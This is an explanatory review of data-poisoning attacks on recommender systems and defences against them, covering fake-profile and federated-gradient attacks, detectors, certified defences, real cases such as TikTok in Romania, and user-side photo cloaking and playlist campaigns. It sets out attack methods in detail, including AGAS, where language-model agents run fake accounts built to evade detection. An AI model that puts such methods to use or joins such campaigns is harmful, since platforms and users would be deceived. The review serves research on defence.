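| None | 0.032% | 0% | 0.084% |
| Synonyms in the title | 0.016% | 0.059% | 0.106% |
| Synonyms and random fake histories | 0.024% | 0.056% | 0.116% |
| Extra punctuation in the title | 0.024% | 0.066% | 0.127% |
| Extra punctuation and random fake histories | 0.032% | 0.055% | 0.147% |
| PUDA | 0.093% | 0.066% | 0.164% |

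Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of text edit. Used alone, the edits achieved little, and on beauty products both lowered the hit ratio. In a separate test, the researchers combined the edits with different fake histories. On all three datasets, histories guided by a substitute recommender worked better than random histories or histories filled with popular items.

The full attack also had a very small effect in absolute terms. If the hit ratios refer to all 40,226 users in the beauty data, about 805 fake accounts increased the number of people who saw a target item from 13 to 37. On Goodreads, extra punctuation alone, without any fake accounts, did as well as PUDA.

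Some platforms may not let outsiders change item text. *AlignPoison* (2026) studies this case for recommenders that generate an item's identifier piece by piece. Its attacker can add interaction histories but cannot change the item descriptions, the prompt or how the system encodes items.

### Text and images together

Recommenders that combine text and images can resist a change to only one of them. If a seller rewrites an item's description but leaves its picture alone, the picture helps keep the item's combined embedding close to where it was. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the text and image together.

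Their attack, VenomRec, averages the embeddings of best-selling items in the target's category to get a destination z\*. It then looks for small changes to the text t and image v that bring the target closer to this destination:

choose t and v to minimise 1 − cos(φ(t, v), z\*)

VenomRec uses a publicly available network, φ, that computes a joint embedding of text and images. It alternates between altering the text and altering the image, changing the words and parts of the image that most affect each other in this network. It identifies these again after each round. Compromised users then add the altered content to the training data.

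Guan and colleagues tested the VenomRec attack and ten others on VIP5, a recommender that uses product text and images, with 0.1 percent of users compromised. The table shows how many users had the target item in their top 20 recommendations under VenomRec, alongside the best result from each group of other attacks.

| Attack | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack using only interactions | 13.3% | 11.9% | 9.2% |
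| Best attack using only text | 5.7% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Best attack using only images | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| Shadowcast (designed for models that combine text and images) | 4.7% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| VenomRec | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% |

Another test on the clothing data added VenomRec's parts one by one. Placing the unaltered item in histories alongside best-sellers got it to 26.7 percent of users, more than any rival attack. Changing the images raised this to 41.7 percent, and then changing the text independently of the images raised it to 56.2 percent. Coordinating the two sets of changes added another 15.5 percentage points.

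In one test with a larger version of VIP5, VenomRec's advantage nearly disappeared on the toys data. Inserting the target at random positions in users' histories reached 95.4 percent of users, compared with about 96 percent for VenomRec. VenomRec kept a clear lead on clothing and sports. Promoting several items at once was much harder. With five targets instead of one, the rate on clothing fell from 71.7 to 13.0 percent.

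These rates probably overstate how often the items would appear in a real shop. Without an attack, VIP5 ranked the item a user chose next in its top 20 for 34 percent of users. That would be remarkably accurate if it had ranked all 23,033 items in the catalogue, so the test probably used a short list of candidates. VenomRec also changes the numerical features that a network extracts from a picture, so an attacker would still need a real picture that produces the changed features.

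Three defences, none of which examines the images, did little to stop VenomRec on the clothing data. A filter for unusual user histories left the rate at 71.7 percent, standardising the text reduced it to 71.0 percent, and removing rare words to 68.2 percent.

### From fake clicks to fake gradients

In a federated recommender, each user's history and embedding stay on that user's device. The server sends out the item embeddings, and each device calculates how they should change to fit its user's behaviour. The device sends back only these changes, called gradients, and the server combines them.

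In a simple version, the system predicts that a user with embedding u will click on an item with embedding v with probability p = σ(u · v). After a click, the device asks the server to move the item by an amount proportional to

(1 − p)u

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with u = 1 and p = 0.2. An honest device sends 0.8. If the server averages the updates from 1,000 devices and the other 999 send 0, the item moves by 0.0008, ignoring the learning rate. A fake account that only clicks has the same small influence. A malicious device, however, can skip the calculation and send 800, which moves the item by 0.8. No single click could produce an update that large, but the server cannot check the device's history.

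The server can limit the size of each update, but an attacker may still strongly influence unpopular items. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) points out that only some devices update any given item. If four honest devices and six malicious ones send updates for an obscure film, the attacker sends most of the updates for that film, even on a service with 6,000 users.

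The attacker also needs to know which direction to move the item, but the users' embeddings are secret. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes several solutions. PipAttack moves the target item towards popular items, A-hum estimates users' embeddings, and FedRecAttack improves such estimates with public information such as reviews. Another attack, UA-FedRec, is meant to make the whole service worse.

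### Steering one group of users

Most attacks that promote an item try to reach everyone, which makes them easier to notice. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, instead promote an item to one group and try to keep it out of other users' recommendations. They give the example of marketing dietary supplements to older people. (The paper on sparse aggregation uses the name Spattack for a different attack.)

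The attacker defines the group by choosing a few items, such as medications and walking canes, that all its members have interacted with. Each malicious device then invents two kinds of user. One kind likes the chosen items and the other likes random items. The device trains embeddings for both and calculates changes to the target item that minimise

−Σ log p(invented group members) − Σ log(1 − p(other invented users))

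where p is the predicted probability that a user will choose the target item. The first sum pulls the item towards the group, and the second pushes it away from everyone else.

This basic version had no effect in tests on two datasets because real groups overlap. For example, older people also watch popular films, and younger people also buy medication. Spattack therefore pushes the two kinds of invented user further apart, expands the attacker's list with similar items and moves the target item closer to the items on that list. It also adjusts the weights of the two sums during training.

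Yan and colleagues made 0.1 percent of users malicious on MovieLens-1M (about six users) and 0.2 percent on the two smaller datasets. Each cell shows the share of users whose top five recommendations included the target item, first in the chosen group and then among everyone else. PSMU and PIECK-UEA are two other attacks that estimate users' embeddings.

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
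|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | 100% / 14.0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| A-hum | 100% / 13.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 9.6% |
| PSMU | 100% / 34.8% | 100% / 32.0% | 1.6% / 0% |
| PIECK-UEA | 100% / 16.0% | 100% / 58.4% | 27.9% / 0.3% |
| Spattack | 100% / 6.3% | 100% / 3.8% | 100% / 6.3% |

Spattack reached the whole group each time and affected other users less than any rival attack that also did so. The groups were small, though, with about 7 people on MovieLens-100K and 61 on Steam, judging by the published percentages.

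The attack was also less selective in longer lists. In the top ten, the item reached 38.4 percent of other users on MovieLens-100K, 12.3 percent on MovieLens-1M and 57.7 percent on Steam. Yan and colleagues score each attack by averaging the share of the group that it reaches and the share of other users that it spares. In the top ten on Steam, PIECK-UEA scored 86.5 percent and Spattack 71.1 percent.

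### Defences on the server

The server cannot inspect users' histories, so most defences limit or discard unusual updates. One method replaces the average with the median. If five devices send 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, the average is 1.04 but the median is 0.1. The defence fails if two of three devices are malicious and the updates are 0, 5 and 5, because the median is then 5.

Yan and colleagues tested Spattack against seven defences. Taking the median of users' updates stopped the attack completely on both MovieLens datasets but not on Steam. Honest updates may have been too scarce on Steam, where the average game has only about 22 genuine players, compared with about 59 viewers for the average film on MovieLens-100K and 270 on MovieLens-1M. The median also stopped working when at least 1 percent of users were malicious, and it made ordinary recommendations less accurate because it ignores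 most users' updates.

With each of the other six defences, the target item still entered the top ten for at least 71 percent of the chosen group on every dataset. Some defences even strengthened the attack. Bulyan, which discards updates that differ too much from the rest, did so in some tests, probably because it also weakened the few honest updates for rarely chosen items. Yan and colleagues suggest combining the median with a few of the updates closest to it, which might preserve more of the honest information, but they did not test this.

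## Can platforms detect poisoned recommendations, and does poisoning happen in practice?

A platform that keeps all its data on its own servers can inspect every account's history, which the server of a federated recommender cannot. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues divide defences into those that remove suspicious data before training and those that train the recommender so that bad data does less harm.

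### Looking for odd accounts and coordinated groups

The simplest detectors check one account at a time, for example by measuring how far its ratings depart from each item's average. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *PORE* that these methods assume fake and genuine ratings follow different statistical patterns. Attackers can adjust their ratings until the difference disappears. When Huang and colleagues attacked a recommender protected by a detector, 5 percent fake profiles still raised the target item's hit ratio to 0.67 percent, about 2.7 times its initial value.

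Other detectors look for groups, on the assumption that one attacker's accounts resemble each other more than strangers' accounts do. Tang and colleagues found some support for this in their own attack. Their fake users chose items about as popular as those real users chose, but formed clusters in the recommender's embedding space. A platform that has identified a few fake users can therefore check their neighbours. The method's weakness is that real people with a shared hobby also form clusters.

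A platform can also monitor the items. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) looks for unusual movement in an item's embedding, but a new product's first genuine ratings can also move its embedding a long way.

### Why most flagged accounts can be real

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake. A detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of real users. It flags

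0.90 × 500 = 450 fake accounts

0.01 × 999,500 = 9,995 real accounts

Only 4.3 percent of the flagged accounts are fake. If the platform deleted every flagged account, it would lose 22 real customers for each fake one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045 percent. The example is not extreme, because 500 fake accounts in a million is a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent, the lowest rate at which Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD.

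A platform can tolerate more false alarms if a flag only leads to a further check, such as a request to confirm a phone number. It can also give flagged accounts less weight in training instead of deleting them.

### Detectors that read what the items are

Most detectors use only the record of which items an account chose. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses the items' titles and descriptions, because a fake profile may combine items that no real person would. First, a filter that needs little computation picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or that mostly choose unpopular items. A small language model then reads the history of each selected account and labels the account real or fake. Li and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for labeling a real one fake.

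The tests used data on film ratings, news reading and clothing purchases, with fake accounts equal to 1 percent of the real ones. The table shows the share of fake accounts each detector caught, then the share of real users it wrongly flagged, both averaged over six attacks.

| Detector | Films (MovieLens-1M) | News (MIND) | Clothing (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect (odd accounts) | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
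| CBS (spreads suspicion between accounts) | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
| GAGE (groups) | 40.3% / 24.9% | 83.3% / 5.3% | 88.9% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA (groups) | 58.9% / 10.1% | 81.4% / 17.1% | 65.0% / 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, without special training | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

The older methods' results vary widely around their averages. On film data, GAGE caught every fake profile from a bandwagon attack but none from a random one.

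SemanticShield had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on examples of all six attacks. But it also caught 96.7 to 100 percent of the fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data. None of the eight attacks was designed to evade a language model. An attack that picks items that plausibly belong together, as PUDA does, might be harder to catch.

SemanticShield's flags would also be less reliable on a platform where fake accounts are rarer. On the film data, it flagged about 4 real users along with 60 fakes. With the same error rates and 500 fakes among a million accounts, it would flag about 700 real users, or about 5,100 with its error rates on the clothing data. That is still far better than the older detectors, but the platform could not safely delete every flagged account.

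### Attacks built to evade detection

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, an attack in which language models run a coordinated group of fake accounts. A coordinating model tracks the target's rank in the recommendations these accounts receive and checks for signs that the platform is discarding their ratings. It then assigns some accounts to promote the target, some to behave like ordinary users and some to stay inactive for a while. The accounts change roles, so they show no fixed pattern.

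On MovieLens-100K, the AGAS attack brought an unpopular film into the top ten for 4.0 percent of users of a matrix factorisation recommender. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 1.4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent without an attack. Five detectors, tested across five datasets, caught 26 to 35 percent of the AGAS accounts, compared with 57 to 92 percent of the accounts from three earlier attacks.

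The detection figures look odd, however. The published accuracy and precision imply that the detectors also flagged more than half of the real users in the AGAS tests, and that flagging accounts at random would have worked better. On MovieLens-100K, one detector appears to have wrongly flagged about 58 percent of real users under AGAS but only 5 to 7 percent under the earlier attacks. Fake accounts can distort a detector's model of normal behaviour, but such a large effect needs confirmation.

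Another recent attack uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce fake users. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) adds a training term that makes these users differ from each other, which hinders detectors that look for groups. In tests on three datasets and five recommenders, the attack promoted items more strongly than earlier attacks and was harder to detect.

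### Limiting each account's influence

A platform that cannot identify fake accounts with certainty can still limit each account's effect on the model. Resnick and Sami proposed such an "influence limiter" for recommenders in 2007. Wang and colleagues describe a current version, LoRec, in their survey of recommenders that use language models. LoRec uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud, and gives suspicious users less weight in training.

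In the earlier example of two linked items, 16 fake profiles were enough for the target to overtake its rival. If the shop counted each fake profile as a fifth of a user, the attacker would need 76. This defence makes the attack harder but does not block it, and real users who look suspicious also lose influence over their recommendations.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does not try to find fake users at all. During training, the platform calculates the small change to the embeddings that would do the most damage, then teaches the recommender to give good results despite it. The quantity to minimise is

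L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ), where Δ = the change of size at most ε that raises L the most

Θ stands for all the embeddings, L is the usual training error and λ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose a user's score is 1.2 for a film they like and 1.0 for the attacker's film. If each score can shift by up to 0.15, in the worst case the liked film falls to 1.05 and the attacker's film rises to 1.15, which puts the attacker's film first. Training therefore favours a gap of more than 0.3.

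This assumes that poisoning has about the same effect as a small shift in the embeddings, and that the platform chooses a suitable ε. If ε is too small, the defence does little, and if it is too large, the recommendations get worse. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) analyses a simplified recommender to explain why the method helps. Its theorem holds only while ε stays below a limit that depends on the length of the user's embedding, so a value that is safe for one user may be too large for another.

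Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, also adapt ε to each user, but for a different reason. They found that an attack reaches only a minority of users, mostly those whose behaviour the recommender already fits well. A recommender that has learned a user's tastes well also learns the false links that fake profiles create between those tastes and the target. Their method, VAT, therefore applies larger changes to users whose behaviour is fitted well and smaller ones to the rest. It reduced the average success of attacks by 21.53 percent and made ordinary recommendations more accurate. If the reduction is relative, as seems likely, nearly four fifths of the attacks' effect remained.

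### A guarantee against any fake ratings

The defences so far have only passed tests against known attacks. PORE, the method of Jia and colleagues, comes with a proof that covers any ratings the fake users could give:

1. The platform draws a random subset of s users and trains a small recommender on their ratings alone.
2. It repeats this many times, 100,000 in the main experiments.
3. Each small recommender votes for the items it would show a user, and the user sees the N items with the most votes.

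A fake user can influence only the small recommenders whose subsets include it. Jia and colleagues used subsets of 500 users from MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, so a single fake user would be absent from about 92 percent of the subsets.

Suppose that 30 percent of the small recommenders vote for a film on a user's list and 10 percent for a film that just missed it. In the worst case, every contaminated recommender votes against the first film and for the second:

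| Fake users | Clean subsets | Film on the list, at least | Rival film, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 91.7% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

The first film is certain to stay ahead with two fake users but not with three. PORE gets a stronger guarantee than this simple calculation by analyzing several items together. For each user, it computes a number r such that at least r of the N original recommendations remain after any attack with up to e fake users.

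The method sacrifices surprisingly little accuracy. On MovieLens-1M, the share of top-ten recommendations that users liked fell from 27.0 to 26.3 percent with one standard algorithm and rose from 32.4 to 36.3 percent with another. But training so many recommenders takes a lot of computation, and Jia and colleagues used only 1,000 for a dataset of ten million ratings.

The guarantee has two larger gaps. First, it weakens quickly as the number of fake users grows. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, or 60 fake users, only about 0.6 percent of the subsets would contain no fake users. Smaller subsets would help, but they give weaker guarantees when there are few fake users. Second, the proof is meant for attacks that degrade the whole service. Someone who wants to promote a product needs only one place in the list, so a guarantee that nine of ten recommendations survive would not stop them.

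### Manipulation on real platforms

Manipulation of ratings, clicks and streams is common on real platforms, but much of it has a different purpose from the attacks in the literature. A fake review, for example, can increase sales just by persuading the shoppers who read it. It is poisoning in the strict sense only if it is meant to change what a recommender learns.

The music service Deezer has published some of the clearest figures. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that up to 85 percent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. These tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of all streams. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8 percent of all streams were fraudulent. Fraudulent streams of AI tracks therefore make up at most about 2.6 percent of all streams, so most of the fraud involved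 other music.

The aim here was to collect royalties, which streaming services pay according to how often a track is played. Fake plays therefore earn a fraudster money even if no real listener hears the music. Deezer (2026), in its announcement of a tool for checking playlists, says that it excludes the fraudulent streams from royalty calculations. Fake plays could also affect recommendations if a recommender trained on them, but Deezer's figures do not measure this.

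The best-documented attempt to influence recommendations comes from Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round in November with almost 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result after the release of intelligence documents alleging covert, coordinated social media campaigns, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024). BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) reports that the intelligence services alleged the campaign cost €1 million and used 25,000 TikTok accounts.

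VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, examined the case and described an apparent "coordinated manipulation of the recommendation algorithm", as quoted in Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*. Networks of accounts posted many videos and comments with certain hashtags and keywords, and influencers received disguised payments. A hashtag with the candidate's name drew 73.2 million views in seven days.

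TikTok's own enforcement report, as quoted by VSquare, supports part of this account. TikTok reported removing a network of 27,217 accounts that used a provider of fake interactions to promote Georgescu and the party AUR. In October 2026, the European Commission said that TikTok risked a fine over the election of 6 percent of its global turnover, according to the press report *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover after 2024 Romania election* (2026).

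If VIGINUM is right, the campaign aimed to influence recommendations, which makes it the closest real case to the laboratory attacks. Its mechanism may have been different, however. The fake activity may have changed what TikTok's recommender learned, or it may only have inflated the popularity signals fed to an unchanged model. The published figures also do not separate views that the fake accounts caused from views due to paid influencers or genuine interest.

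### What offline tests leave out

In a typical experiment, researchers add all the fake profiles to a public dataset at once and train the recommender a single time. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that real attackers have limited knowledge and money and must avoid detection. Experiments can imitate some of these limits, for example by hiding the model from the attacker, but they rarely include the platform's daily operation.

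One missing element is the retraining schedule. An attack has no effect on the learned model until the platform next trains it, and by then genuine users have added more data. An adaptive attack such as AGAS also gets no feedback on its latest moves until the model is updated. When training stops can also matter. Zhang and colleagues checked a recommender ten times during training and found that most of the users an attack ever reached moved in and out of its reach several times.

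Experiments also leave out account checks, because the fake profiles already exist when the experiment starts. If a platform blocked four out of five fake registrations, an attacker who needed 500 accounts would have to attempt 2,500. Platforms do block accounts on a large scale. TikTok stopped nearly 100,000 fake accounts in Romania in the second half of 2024, according to *TikTok reports massive cheating in Romanian elections; multiple disinformation networks*. Researchers know exactly which accounts are fake in an experiment, but nobody knows how many fake accounts TikTok missed, so the figure doesn't show how well its checks work.

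A platform can block an attack without finding any fake accounts if it excludes the promoted item from recommendations. Wendel reports that Deezer removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Fake plays cannot get an AI-generated track recommended, however well they imitate real listeners, unless the track gets past Deezer's detector for AI music.

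Some differences between experiments and live platforms favour the attacker. The Romanian campaign reportedly paid real influencers, whose accounts have genuine histories and followers, so detectors of fake profiles are unlikely to flag them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that websites increasingly let AI agents rate, review and buy things for users. As this becomes normal, automated behaviour will be a weaker sign that an account is fake.

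## When do ordinary users poison a system for their own ends?

Some people alter the data they supply to stop strangers' software from recognising them in the street, and others do it to get a recommender to suggest a musician they like. This is technically data poisoning, although they change only their own photos or playlists and their motives have nothing to do with theft or fake sales.

### Cloaking photos

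Some companies collect photos from the web and use them to identify people in new pictures. One of them, Clearview AI, had gathered more than 3 billion by 2020. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, present a tool that alters people's photos before they post them. The changes, called cloaks, are meant to be invisible to humans. For each photo x, Fawkes takes a photo t of a very different-looking person and solves

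choose δ to minimise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(t), such that the visible change is less than ρ

Here f is a face recognition network, δ is the cloak and ρ is the limit on how much the photo may visibly change.

Suppose embeddings were positions on a line, with Alice's real face at 0 and Bob's at 4. Alice posts only cloaked photos, which the network places at 10. When a street camera photographs her, the network places that photo at 0, and the closest stored face is Bob's. The system identifies her as Bob, or finds no match if a distance of 4 exceeds its threshold. A system that trains on Alice's photos learns the wrong features for her, and one that only stores embeddings has the wrong embedding for her.

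Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users more than 95 percent of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the user's photos in the training data were uncloaked, an additional false identity, called a "Sybil", helped keep protection above 80 percent.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that the tests on commercial services used a database of only 50 pictures and counted only the best match, whereas police often look through a longer list of candidates. Their tool, LowKey, moves each photo's embedding as far as possible from the original instead of towards another person's. It calculates the change on four networks at once, both with and without blurring the altered photo, so that the cloak is more likely to work on unknown systems. The calculation also includes the steps that find and straighten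 the face.

Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the database photos of 100 people, then searched for those people with new, unaltered photos. The table shows how often the correct person was the top match or in the top 50.

| Service and measure | Unaltered photos | LowKey | Fawkes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 0.6% | 77.5% |
| Amazon, best 50 | 95.4% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 0.1% | 74.2% |

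### Published photos stay as they are

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no cloak can protect people for long, because the user cannot improve a photo's cloak once a company has copied the photo, but the company can still change its network. Faces change slowly enough for old photos to remain useful for many years, so a cloak must fool every network that anyone builds during that time.

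Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for a company to exploit this advantage. The first is to train its network to resist cloaking. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can cloak photos of celebrities and teach its network to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. Before this training, a standard network misidentified cloaked users in 55 to 77 percent of new photos, compared with 8 percent for other people. Afterwards, it recognised cloaked users as reliably as anyone else.

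The second is to wait. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, worked only against the network its designers had used to compute the cloaks. An April 2021 update worked against several others but failed against MagFace, which had been published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had trained further on faces.

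Updating the tool did not help people who had already posted photos with the old one. When half of a user's photos had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, a network that the new cloak could fool completely had an error rate of only 6 percent. One photo without any cloak also greatly weakened the protection. In the example with Alice, a friend might post an unaltered picture with an embedding of 1, which is closer to the embedding of her real face than Bob's is. Companies can also use only photos that predate cloaking tools.

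The experiments are stronger evidence against these two tools than against future cloaks. The evidence that a company could defeat LowKey by waiting for a newer network comes from a single network, which was slightly less accurate than the best face recognisers and was not in any known commercial system. A company could get around the loss of accuracy by running its most accurate network first and using the more robust one only for uncertain matches. The broader argument depends on recognition continuing to improve, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider likely. They conclude that people need legislation rather than better cloaks.

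They also warn that cloaks can leave people worse off. Someone who would otherwise have kept their photos offline might post them because they trust the tool. Cloaks can also attract attention. A detector trained on examples found 99.8 percent of cloaked photos, and 99.8 percent of the photos it flagged were cloaked.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, retested both tools alongside new cloaks that look like Instagram filters. The table shows how often three networks, published between 2015 and 2019, still matched an altered photo with its own original. "Moon" is a black-and-white filter.

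| Cloak | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Moon, trained against ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, trained against ArcFace and VGGFace2 | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The hardest test for a cloak is comparing the cloaked photo with its own original. When Lagogiannis and colleagues compared different photos of the same person, after cropping them to the face, LowKey did about as well as the stronger filters.

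The cropping may explain part of LowKey's recovery. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how researchers had tested 13 methods of this kind. Real systems align and crop the face first, but most tests gave the network the whole photo or a rough crop, which can distort the results in either direction. One method designed for aligned faces did 25 percentage points better under realistic conditions, and LowKey's design also includes alignment.

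Most of the cloaks that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested lost protection in a realistic system. With a standard method called MI-FGSM, the share of altered photos that no longer matched their originals fell from 54.8 to 24.4 percent. With the researchers' own newer method, it fell from 92.9 to 86.0 percent. On three modern recognisers not used to design the cloaks, MI-FGSM lost 90 to 98 percent of its protection and the newer method lost 20 to 69 percent. Most of this loss could be avoided by including alignment when calculating the cloaks. In the first test, this raised the success rate to 74.6 percent for MI-FGSM and 98.2 percent for the newer method.

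Cloaking can fail when the searcher has a cloaked photo. If Alice's cloaked pictures all have embeddings near 10, a search with one of them finds the rest. In a test in *Protego* (2025), searches found 71.7 percent of the matching photos when none had protection. The Protego cloak reduced this to 18.1 percent by spreading a person's photos apart in the embedding space. Without that feature, the figure was 78.5 percent, higher than with no cloak. Lagogiannis and colleagues also found that their filters protected less when both photos had the same filter.

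A company can also try to remove the cloak. In *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used image-processing networks to restore photos protected by Chameleon, a more recent tool. Most of these networks substantially weakened the protection. The researchers propose a cloak that depends on a secret key, and they train it against a simulated restorer. It resisted the restoration methods they tried, but a company that keeps the photos can try again with later methods.

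Cloaks are becoming easier to use. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which needs one photo of the user. It generates eight artificial pictures of the same face and calculates a single mask that the user can add to any later photo. Averaged over six networks, 81 to 88 percent of the masked photos had someone else as their closest match. As in the other recent tests, the networks had not trained on examples of the cloak, so the objection that a company can adapt or wait still applies.

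### Is temporary protection worth having?

Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that cloaks offer no guarantee, but argue that this is the wrong standard for people who face much more powerful opponents. Their example is a man who posts about political activism under a pseudonym. If the police photograph him at a protest, a cloak makes an automatic match with his online pictures less likely. An analyst might still identify him, but nobody has time to do that for millions of people. Widespread use would also show how many people object to being tracked.

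This reply works best for someone who needs only short-term protection. It is weaker for someone whose old posts could still cause trouble in ten years, because the company may keep the photos and search them again. Lagogiannis and colleagues agree that users need clear information about such limits.

Few people use cloaks regularly, partly because they dislike how the photos look. In a survey of 630 people, the Moon filter was the most acceptable of the six cloaks rated, although it changed the photos most. But participants rated a version trained only against ArcFace, which gave almost no protection against VGGFace2. They did not rate the stronger version, which can distort noses or add ghostly shapes around a person.

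### Fans who edit their playlists

A group of users can also coordinate to influence a recommender, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could promote a little-known artist's new song by each adding it to one existing playlist. The recommender learns from everyone's playlists which songs tend to follow which, and suggests songs to continue a listener's playlist.

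Where fans placed the song in a playlist mattered a great deal. One strategy puts it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. When a song appears in only one playlist, that fan supplies all the evidence the recommender has about what follows it, whereas a single fan hardly changes what it learns about a song that appears in 10,000. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so fans had many chances to use this strategy.

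Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated this with a recommender that Deezer had used for its customers and a million playlists from Spotify. They measured the amplification:

amplification = (increase in the share of playlists that get the song as a recommendation) / (share of playlists that the fans edited)

An amplification of 1 means the song's share of recommendations matches the fans' share of playlists. The table shows average amplification, with the resulting share of playlists in brackets.

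| Playlists edited | Random position | After the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 (0%) | 22.8 (0.46%) |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 (0.34%) | 16.4 (1.6%) |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 (0.86%) | 10.7 (2.1%) |

Small groups achieved an amplification of up to 25, or 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances. Always placing the song in the same position, such as first or fifth, achieved almost nothing. Larger groups did better with a second strategy, placing the song just before songs that are popular in the group's playlists. A group with 2 percent of all playlists achieved an amplification of about 10 this way.

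To find rare songs, fans need to know how often each song appears in the training data, which they can estimate from public stream counts. A group with 1 percent of playlists achieved over 85 percent of the full effect this way, even though the counts were from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017.

Each recommendation the song gains displaces another song. In the simulation, these losses were spread across songs at every level of popularity, and no other artist lost nearly as much as the promoted one gained. Judging by the usual measures of accuracy, listeners would notice little difference. Even when the fans controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the song's recommendations replaced one that the listener would have found relevant.

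### What separates this from fraud

A recommender cannot distinguish 200 fans from one person with 200 fake profiles if the playlists are the same. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner require each participant to be a real user and to make at most one change to a playlist, so that it remains pleasant to listen to. They do not require the fan to like the song being promoted or ever play it. A fan who does listen to it gives the platform largely honest information, although the song's position in the playlist is calculated. Someone who adds it only as a favour is closer to a paid reviewer.

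A campaign that uses genuine accounts is still dishonest if it hides who is behind it, as with the reported payments to influencers in Romania. Fans who organise in public are easier to defend, because the platform and other artists can see what they are doing and respond. Cloaking is harder to do openly, because a company that knows the method can train against it. Lagogiannis and colleagues count deniability as an advantage of their filters, since users can say they just like the look. The argument for this secrecy is that the company took the photos without asking.

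Who is harmed also matters. A successful cloak mainly harms a company that wants to identify people without their consent, but it could also harm a stranger if the system names them instead. Fans who promote a song take recommendations away from artists who have done nothing to them. The platform may lose nothing. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a mathematical analysis of users who coordinate to promote content, finds that the strategies it studies can even benefit the platform.

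The outcome could change if many groups did the same. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments with two groups pursuing separate aims and finds that, in recommenders, a group's size mattered more than how varied its members were. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use their method too. By their figures, 200 fans of an unknown singer could get a song recommended for about 0.5 percent of playlists, while a star whose fans edited 20,000 playlists could reach about 20 percent.
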